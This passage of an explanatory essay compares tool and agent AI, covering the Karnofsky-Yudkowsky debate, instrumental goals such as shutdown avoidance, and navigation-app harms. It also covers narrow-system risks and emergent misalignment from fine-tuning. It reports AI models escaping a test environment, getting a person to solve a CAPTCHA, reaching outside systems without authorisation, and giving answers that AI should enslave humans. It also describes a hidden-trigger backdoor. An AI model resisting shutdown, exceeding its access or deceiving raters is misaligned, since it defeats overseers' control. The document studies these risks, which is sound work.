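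All the examples involve programs that compare possible reports. They don't show whether a general tool could use a fixed format instead, as Karnofsky had in mind.

### Karnofsky's rejoinders

In the comments below Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact. He used AIXI, a mathematical description by Marcus Hutter of an agent that maximises reward across computable environments. Nobody can run AIXI exactly, but Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation, and proposed this procedure:

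1. The program computes the best policy and prints it by a fixed method. It answers questions about the policy's effects by another fixed method, and contains no instructions for carrying the policy out.
2. People study the policy and adjust the program until the policy looks both safe and desirable.
3. They carry it out by other means.
4. Once the program has reliably produced good policies, they automate more of the process.

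He thought this was better than developing a theory of safe goals before any general AI existed, because developers could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has nothing suitable to print. It predicts only its own future inputs, using a vast range of programs as models, and these need not contain anything a person would recognise as a car or a tree. Its plans are only output signals. He also doubted that a fixed method could answer questions about a plan's effects. Suppose there are two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and only one saves her music collection. A good answer would mention the music, but every plan has countless effects, and the program would need a way to pick out the ones people care about.

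Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers solve such problems all the time. He could not have made sense of Google Maps' raw calculations, but its interface shows where a route goes and why. Yudkowsky objected that anyone can win this kind of argument by choosing a convenient comparison, and offered the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict people's film ratings, as a counterexample. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that the contestants had good tools for finding this out, but admitted that this was only an intuition.

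Modern route-finders partly support Karnofsky. Nobody could read through 18.8 GiB of hub labels and see why a route is best, but the program's answer is a list of roads that anyone can check against a map. The method can be opaque as long as people can check the result independently, which might not be possible for the plans Yudkowsky had in mind.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of the argument. He had once thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate to explain why so few experts worried about AI with the wrong goals (Karnofsky 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*). In his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that he did not see any AI researchers use the distinction in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That is weak evidence against the argument, since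 researchers may not have thought about it.

Karnofsky's technical reasons are better. He thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its behaviour, might produce an effective agent more quickly and easily than an effective tool. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also makes it very hard to see how a system reaches its results. His tool depended on a visible list of actions and scores, which a trained network does not provide. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that they would prove infeasible.

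Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* reports that he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could, but that the odds of things going well anyway are roughly even.

### Instrumental goals

Resistance to being switched off is a separate problem from misleading reports, and the usual argument about it uses a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that such a robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so being off is very bad by its own measure. More computers and energy would let it play more or better. It would also protect its goal from changes, because if it came to prefer draughts, it would neglect chess.

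Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless something counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Bostrom calls such aims instrumental, meaning useful for achieving something else. He argues that a few of them are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

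Survival helps an agent achieve its goal when success is more likely if the agent keeps running than if someone switches it off. Call these two probabilities of success p and s. Apart from any side effects, an action that lowers the chance of being switched off by q raises the chance of success by q(p − s). For a robot with p = 0.9 and s = 0.1, lowering the chance of being switched off from 60 to 10 per cent (q = 0.5) adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the probability of success. If the owner would finish the job just as well by hand, s equals p and the action adds nothing.

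The argument therefore applies to a system only if:

- its objective depends on what happens in the world later on;
- its world model represents the fact that being switched off would affect that objective;
- its options include some that make being switched off less likely;
- it selects options by their predicted results, and nothing in its objective or its rules outweighs the gain.

Avoiding shutdown would not help a route-finder meet its goal, because the length of a path is the same whether or not the program is running. It would not help an ordinary chess program either. The program selects moves by their predicted results, but it scores only positions on the board, and no legal move can prevent a shutdown. Omohundro's robot is different because he gave it the goal of playing chess in the world and the ability to act there.

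Karnofsky objects in a 2012 essay that Omohundro builds his conclusion into his definition of an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Omohundro's argument to show that all general AI will resist its users. The argument covers only agents with certain objectives, so they would also have to show that general systems will be such agents.

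General intelligence is not necessary either. The delivery robot meets all four conditions with a map of five towns, because an engineer put the switch and the guard into the graph. Breadth matters because a general world model would contain switches, guards, money and computers without anyone having to add them, and removing them all might make the system useless.

Self-preservation may also matter less to software than to people. Bostrom points out that a program can copy itself, so keeping its goals unchanged may be more important to it than keeping any one machine running. Even so, an agent might sometimes change its goals, for example by adopting a new final goal of keeping its promises if others would deal with it only on that condition.

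In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test how far the thesis holds for an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom expected, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. But we cannot predict what any particular system will do from a bias over random desires, and developers do not choose objectives at random.

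### Which conditions language models meet

A large language model shares few of the route-finder's safeguards. Its possible outputs are texts, which can contain lies, threats or, if the model is connected to other software, commands. It also has information about users, computers and off switches. For example, a chatbot can sensibly explain what happens when a company withdraws a model.

A general system's equivalent of the route-finder's score is harder to identify. A model trained only to predict text does not search for the reply with the best consequences, and nothing in its training measured what a reader did next. But developers then reward the model for giving answers that people like and for completing tasks. If a rater misses the error in a pleasing false answer, that answer is rewarded as much as a true one. Training can therefore favour deception even if the model never calculates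 that deception would be rewarded.

Researchers do not yet know whether a trained model has an objective that depends on its continued operation. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks does not prove that it has adopted finishing tasks as a goal, just as a dog that sits for biscuits may have learned only to sit. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the model's internal workings, which researchers only partly understand.

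The behaviour of AI models in tests gives some evidence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites two cases. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and another OpenAI model found a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both models found options that the testers had not listed. In July 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation. A route-finder cannot do this, because its output is a path on a map and not a command to another computer.

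The o1 and CAPTCHA cases support the idea that models take intermediate steps towards a task. They are little evidence about whether models try to survive, because nobody was about to switch these models off. A better test would give a model the same task twice, with a shutdown due before it finishes. In one version the shutdown leaves the task undone, and in the other someone else completes it. If the model interfered with the shutdown only in the first version, its behaviour would fit Bostrom's argument. If it interfered equally in both, the cause might be something else, such as imitating stories about rebellious machines.

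### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if general tools are possible, people may prefer agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning, because every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem. The "want" in his title refers to the incentives of the people who build and use AI.

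Having a person approve every step makes a system less efficient. If a job takes 200 steps and each approval takes ten seconds, the approvals alone take 33 minutes. Yudkowsky had already pointed out in 2012 that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically. Share-trading programs act within microseconds, too fast for a person to approve each trade.

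A tool might also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that the best plan for a goal uses all the resources of the person in charge, including the AI, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. This argument applies to a tool that can include itself in its plans, which a route-finder cannot do.

In a 2011 email, Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Connecting a route-finder to a car is still not easy, but Waymo's driverless taxis show that it was tempting. Companies are also building general-purpose models into increasingly agent-like products. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* gives two examples: OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and Anthropic's "computer use" feature for Claude. The simplest explanation,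 given in If Anyone Builds It, is that agents make business sense and customers want them.

These products, which appeared after the chatbots, show that companies build and sell agents, but not how much of people's use of AI involves them. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) looks back at Karnofsky's claim that tools should be the default picture of AGI, and welcomes it as relatively concrete. The claim was doing fairly well at that time, because ChatGPT, a system of considerable breadth, had become famous as a tool that answered questions and left any action to the user. By 2025 its makers were selling a version that could take actions itself. Karnofsky was right that a broad system can run as a tool, but the products of 2025 count against his expectation that it would usually stay one.

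Branwen's claim that tools are less intelligent is only partly right. A route-finder gains nothing from being able to act, because the map already contains everything it needs. It returns the same route on a phone as in a driverless car. Acting helps when information is missing. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, a model can discover the rules only by making moves. Most problems people bring to a general system are more like those games than like finding a route on a complete map.

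This also weakens Karnofsky's separation between calculating and acting. The separation still holds in one respect, because a language model produces only text, and people can stop it from acting by disconnecting the software that carries out its commands. But an agent that looks things up, runs code and tries out partial solutions is acting in order to calculate. If that software were disconnected, the agent would still give advice, but on many questions the advice would be worse.

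## Whether narrow systems are safe

If it is hard to make a general system as harmless as a satnav, developers could build only narrow systems instead. Most of these could not score better by deceiving people or staying switched on. But a program can still cause harm that is not part of its objective, as route-finders already have.

### Costs that nobody included

A navigation app usually minimises the driver's travel time, a measure that leaves out the noise, fumes and accidents that affect people living along the route. In *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, Lorente Martínez argues that apps therefore encourage rat-running, which means cutting through narrow residential streets to avoid a jam on a main road. He cites an experiment by Aya Kojima and colleagues, who found that some navigation systems did encourage rat-running and that the practice put pedestrians at greater risk.

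Suppose the one-minute road from C to B on the five-town map passes a primary school. The quickest route from A to E, A–C–B–D–E, uses that road and takes 11 minutes. Two other routes, A–B–D–E and A–C–E, avoid it and take 12. If the cost function adds a penalty of more than a minute for passing the school, the program returns one of those instead. Each driver then loses a minute, so 600 drivers lose ten hours in total. Somebody has to decide whether a quieter road outside the school is worth that delay, and an app that minimises only travel time in effect gives the quieter road no value.

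For *Traffic jam by GPS* (2024), Schade, Savino and colleagues collected 90 news reports of separate incidents that journalists or residents blamed on navigation technology, mostly in Britain and the United States. In 59 of them, apps had sent traffic onto residential routes or shortcuts. Another 21 involved heavy lorries on unsuitable roads, including one that got stuck on a level crossing in the Kent village of East Farleigh. Because the researchers searched for reports of harm, these numbers cannot show how common such incidents are or whether apps do more harm than good.

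Some of the blame may also be misplaced. Segarra (2018), in *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes*, reports that residents of Baxter Street, one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles, blamed apps for a rise in traffic and crashes. An app that ignores gradients could well send strangers up such a hill, but the residents' account alone does not prove that apps caused the crashes.

Lorente Martínez proposes that apps still look for a good route for the individual driver, but also take into account its effect on everyone else. One method he discusses gives every driver an equal allowance of tokens, which nobody can buy or exchange. Drivers spend tokens on routes that burden others and earn them on routes that help, so they can save tokens for urgent trips. He admits that a company has little reason to do this alone, because its users would get slower routes than its competitors' users.

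He also argues that a harmful side effect becomes a design choice when developers know about it and leave it in place. This seems fair where the developers could fix it, but others can too. A council can close a street to through traffic, which removes the link from every app's graph. Schade and colleagues found that most measures by local governments worked, while residents' own efforts were much less successful.

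### Directions towards a fire

Missing information can be more dangerous than a factor missing from the algorithm's objective. In December 2017 a wildfire closed part of Interstate 405 in Los Angeles, and thousands of drivers looked for another way through the hills. Officials said that apps had sent some of them into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders, according to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). LAist suggests that the algorithm may have favoured empty roads near the flames because nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. Orange County Coast's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* reports that a city council motion gave a similar explanation.

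CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) confirms that the police feared this, though the advice it reports is milder than some headlines suggested. A police spokesman said drivers could keep using the apps but should be careful near the fires. It is unclear how many drivers the apps misdirected. Carrier Management (2017) mentions complaints on Twitter, but a police press officer told Jalopnik that the department knew of no specific incidents (*LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*). Waze said it had marked about 150 stretches of road as closed but had trouble keeping up with the fires.

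An optimiser is especially vulnerable to errors of this kind because it is more likely to choose a road whose travel time is set too low. Suppose a fire empties the road from C to E on the five-town map, so the app lowers its travel time from 10 minutes to 6. A–C–E now appears to take 8 minutes and becomes the best route. The algorithm would recommend the burning road every time, whereas a driver who picked one of the seven possible routes at random would use it three times out of seven.

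### When everyone takes the quickest route

A route-finder can also make things worse even when its map is right and every driver gets the best available route. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the underlying problem in 1968. In *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, Tittel works through an example with 4,000 drivers making the same trip.

Drivers can go through junction P or junction Q. Each route has one narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and one wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through P and last on the route through Q. If the drivers divide evenly, each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would take 65.01 minutes, so no driver has a reason to switch.

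The city then builds a link from P to Q that takes no time to drive, which lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so it is quicker than a wide road whatever the other drivers do. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads, and every trip now takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to either old route takes 40 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 85 in total.

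The new link would be useful if only some drivers took it. The first driver to use it finishes in 40.01 minutes, saving about 25 minutes, and delays 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in total. The average travel time therefore falls slightly, although Tittel says it rises. It keeps falling until 500 drivers use the link, then rises.

| | Time on the old routes | Time through the link | Average |
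|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 65 minutes | – | 65 minutes |
| Link open, all drivers choose for themselves | 85 minutes (nobody uses them) | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Link open to 500 drivers only | 67.5 minutes | 45 minutes | 64.7 minutes |

The best arrangement on average is hard to maintain, because any one of 3,500 drivers could save more than 20 minutes by switching routes. Tolls can remove that incentive. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) gives a general formula for charging drivers for the delay they cause others. On a narrow road with 2,250 drivers, each driver delays the rest by about 22.5 minutes in total. If drivers value the toll on each narrow road at 22.5 minutes, all three routes cost them the equivalent of 90 minutes in time and tolls, so nobody gains by switching. Dijkstra's algorithm could stay the same, with the tolls added to the road costs it uses.

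The paradox depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the link in Tittel's example cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40. The link slows trips only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, and above 9,000 nobody uses it. Nagurney and Nagurney describe the same pattern in Braess's original network, where the paradox occurs only at intermediate levels of demand.

They also list cases in which closing a road seemed to speed up traffic. New York closed 42nd Street on Earth Day in 1990, and the expected jam did not happen. Stuttgart added a street to ease congestion in the centre, but congestion got worse, then improved when the city closed the street again. These cases fit the theory, but many of the reports come from newspapers, and nobody controlled how many people drove. Some New Yorkers may have left their cars at home because they expected chaos.

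### Whether apps make traffic worse

The paradox can arise with or without computers when drivers each choose the quickest route. Drivers in Minneapolis–St Paul took exactly the quickest route on only about a third of trips, so apps could bring real traffic closer to the situation Braess described. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) argues that they do, because giving all drivers their own shortest path moves the system towards an equilibrium that is inefficient for society. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which some traffic may fail to get through and instead queue at the starting point, depending partly on how many drivers follow an app.

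In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes recommended by Google Maps, TomTom and other services. They raised the share of drivers who followed an app from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took a slightly imperfect version of the fastest route, to represent people's limited knowledge of the roads.

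When traffic was light, the apps usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, the benefit depended on the city and the app. When every driver in Milan used Google Maps or TomTom, emissions were 19 to 22 per cent lower than with no app. In Rome, emissions fell at first as more drivers used an app, but with four of the six services they eventually rose above the original level, by about 9 per cent for Bing Maps and 2 per cent for Google Maps. A route that saves fuel for one driver may not do so when thousands take it, and TomTom's eco-routing option, which takes fuel into account, followed much the same pattern as the other services.

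The 2026 journal version of *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* examines the cause using an artificial grid of streets. When all the cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route, even though the cars used fewer streets. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the benefit levelled off. Concentrating traffic therefore seems to do most harm where streams of cars get in one another's way.

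These simulations appear to contradict the complaints about residential streets, because the apps moved traffic towards motorways and main roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on such roads rose from about 18 to 36 per cent. However, Cornacchia and colleagues asked the apps for routes on future dates, so the recommendations reflected typical traffic rather than a particular morning's jams. Drivers rat-run to avoid jams, so the simulations may have missed much of it. A city can also have less traffic on side streets overall while a few streets next to a busy motorway get far more.

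### A narrow program in a dangerous field

A route-finder can do only limited harm because it can choose only among roads. If someone reversed its objective so that it chose longer routes, it would waste hours of a driver's time. Other narrow programs choose from more dangerous options.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment with a program that proposes molecules for new medicines. The program normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but for the experiment the researchers made it favour them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, within six hours the program had generated 40,000 molecules above the chosen threshold, and it predicted that some would be more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not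 make any of the molecules.

Urbina and colleagues concluded that designing toxic molecules on a computer now takes little time, effort or computing power, though it still requires some expertise in chemistry or toxicology. They meant the paper as a warning to others in drug discovery. They also pointed out that people with moral objections had supervised their experiment, and that someone else might remove that safeguard.

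A month later, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) disputed the alarm in *A different shade of grey*. The article's subtitle calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". His objection is a good reason not to treat 40,000 predictions as 40,000 new weapons, since a longer list adds little if would-be attackers cannot make and use the agents they already know about. The figure also counts a model's predictions, which nobody could responsibly check by making the molecules.

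The objection is about how much danger the experiment added, not whether a narrow system can be dangerous. The program had no goals about people, could not act in the world and could do only one kind of task. But by reversing a single criterion, people made it search for poisons instead of medicines.

Since 2022, developers of leading language models have begun testing whether their models give users dangerous help with chemistry and biology. A general-purpose model might supply some of the expertise that a user of a specialised program lacks, which would weaken the limit that Urbina and colleagues acknowledged. A narrow program can therefore become more dangerous even if it doesn't change.

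### Proposals to rely on specialised systems

Specialised systems can also be very useful. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Several researchers have proposed getting most of the benefits of AI from systems built for limited tasks.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs some task, such as translating documents or designing machine parts. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services, and he objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. One of the services develops new services, so people can have one built when no existing service does what they need. The collection as a whole could eventually match or exceed human ability at every task, without any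 one agent being in charge of it.

Drexler argues that a service can have broad knowledge and still have a strictly limited task. A translation service, for example, may need to know about surgery, cricket and contract law to translate well. His services therefore lack one of the route-finder's safeguards, which is that its map does not represent the user or the off switch. They rely more on limits to each service's task and resources, and on human supervision.

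Drexler also has an answer to the problem of programs that choose reports for their effect on the reader. A program can look for advice that would produce good results if the client followed it, without looking for wording that makes the client more likely to follow it. But he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

Drexler's proposal is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. The forecast has been only moderately accurate, since he emphasised specialised components, whereas the best-known AI products of 2026 are general-purpose models that translate, write programs and give advice. This does not refute the recommendation. Drexler also has a chapter on the risks that would remain, including criminals using the services, addictive applications, and developers using the services to build dangerous agents more easily.

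*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that people deliberately not build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre reads the "A" in AGI as "autonomous" and thinks the main danger comes from this combination. He wants people to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties, such as a driverless taxi, which lacks generality.

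To enforce this, he proposes strict legal liability for the most dangerous combination, safety rules that tighten as a system gains more of the three properties, and limits on computing power. The limits are 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. Regulators could measure computing power more easily than generality, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The limits would not have stopped the experiment with toxic molecules, which relied on readily available software and a public database.

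Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a broadly capable "Scientist AI" without agency. It would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It is closer to the tool proposals in the previous section than to specialised systems, and it shows that people who want safer AI disagree about whether to give up breadth or agency.

### A legal definition of generality

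Any rule that favours narrow systems needs a way to distinguish them from general ones. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides one way by defining a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how its provider places it on the market, and can form part of many different applications. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

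The phrase "significant generality" doesn't specify how general a model must be. Under an explanatory recital, a model counts if it has at least a billion parameters and its developers trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, for example by having it predict the next word. Read literally, this might include the largest of the Manhattan taxi models, which had 1.5 billion parameters but could produce only routes.

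The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a different rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but only transcribes speech does not count, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Training compute therefore helps to classify models, but someone still has to check what each model can do.

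Narrow systems can count as high-risk under the Act. Its separate rules for high-risk uses can cover a program that only ranks job applications or a safety component in a system for managing road traffic. These rules depend mainly on what a system is for, so breadth is not the only reason a system may be regulated.

### Assembling a broad system from narrow parts

A system made of narrow programs may not itself be narrow. One program could turn a traveller's request into a graph, a second find the route, a third buy the tickets and a fourth write to the hotel. Connecting enough such programs would produce a system with a wide range of abilities, and if it ran without supervision it would also be an agent.

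Drexler accepts the first half of this, since he thinks combining well-focused skills is the best way to build broad ones. He denies that the result must behave like a single agent with a single goal. A city's shops, buses and hospitals provide a wide range of services, but no overall plan directs them. Building a system from separate parts also lets people inspect and limit what passes between them, and have one part check another.

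This reply works better against the fear of a single scheming machine than against the fear of accidents. Twenty services can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing each service separately leaves most of the interactions untested. Such tests can miss problems like Braess's paradox, in which each driver's directions are correct and the harm appears only when all the drivers follow them. Drexler himself says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study.

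The objection also assumes that something can coordinate the parts. A shortest-path program and a ticketing program can do a travel agent's job only if someone or something decides that the trip needs both, formulates a problem for each and notices when an answer makes no sense. If people do this, the system is slower but they remain in control. If a program does it for any request that comes in, that program must itself handle a wide range of tasks. A rule could therefore focus on the coordinator, which in current products is usually a large language model.

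### Where to draw the line

Breadth is a matter of degree, as the dispute over measures of generality showed, so any boundary will separate systems that are nearly the same. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, models trained with 0.9 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^23 operations fall on opposite sides, though users might not be able to tell them apart.

Laws often draw lines of this kind. A driver at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 29, but a 30 mile-an-hour limit still prevents a lot of harm. A vague boundary is a serious problem only if many important cases are close to it, or if people can easily evade it. Route-finders and the leading language models are both far from the boundary.

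The more serious worry is that developers could get around a limit on training operations. They have an incentive to stay just below any threshold, and better training methods let them obtain the same abilities with less computing power. Regulators would therefore have to keep revising the limit or test abilities directly.

### General models with one job

Many systems that look narrow are built on general-purpose models. A shop's chatbot may answer only questions about deliveries because it has been instructed to, but the model behind it can also discuss medicine and write programs. Companies often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on examples of a single task. This can unexpectedly change the model's behaviour far outside that task.

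For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called about 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions they had selected misaligned. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

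Models that the team trained on secure code showed almost none of this behaviour, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Flawed code was not enough either, because a model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class answered other questions normally. One interpretation is that the original examples taught the model to behave like an assistant willing to harm the user, and that this carried over to other subjects.

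Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In some of their models, about 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

Harmless training can also have side effects, which matters because most businesses do not train on harmful examples like those in these experiments. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, well-meant instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. The changes were much smaller than those from harmful data, but the people doing the training would not have intended any change.

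A company that tested its model only on the intended task would miss such changes, and a few extra questions might not reveal them. If 6 per cent of answers to unrelated questions are bad, a tester who asks ten independent questions has about a 54 per cent chance of seeing no bad answers. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without seeing the misbehaviour.

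The damage seems fairly easy to repair once someone has found it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) identified patterns inside the model that became more active in the misaligned versions, including one they linked to a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. Monitoring those patterns might also give an early warning, but only to people with access to the model's internals.

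Another way to make a general model safer in a single job is to restrict what its output can do. Drexler recommends limiting the information and resources that cross a system's boundaries, regardless of how the system works inside. For example, a company could let a language model propose a route but accept only a list of connected roads, and have a short program check the list and add up the travel times. A hidden flaw in the model could then do little more harm than sending the driver on a longer route. The company could not use such a check for its customer-service chatbot, because no short program can tell whether a paragraph of advice is honest.
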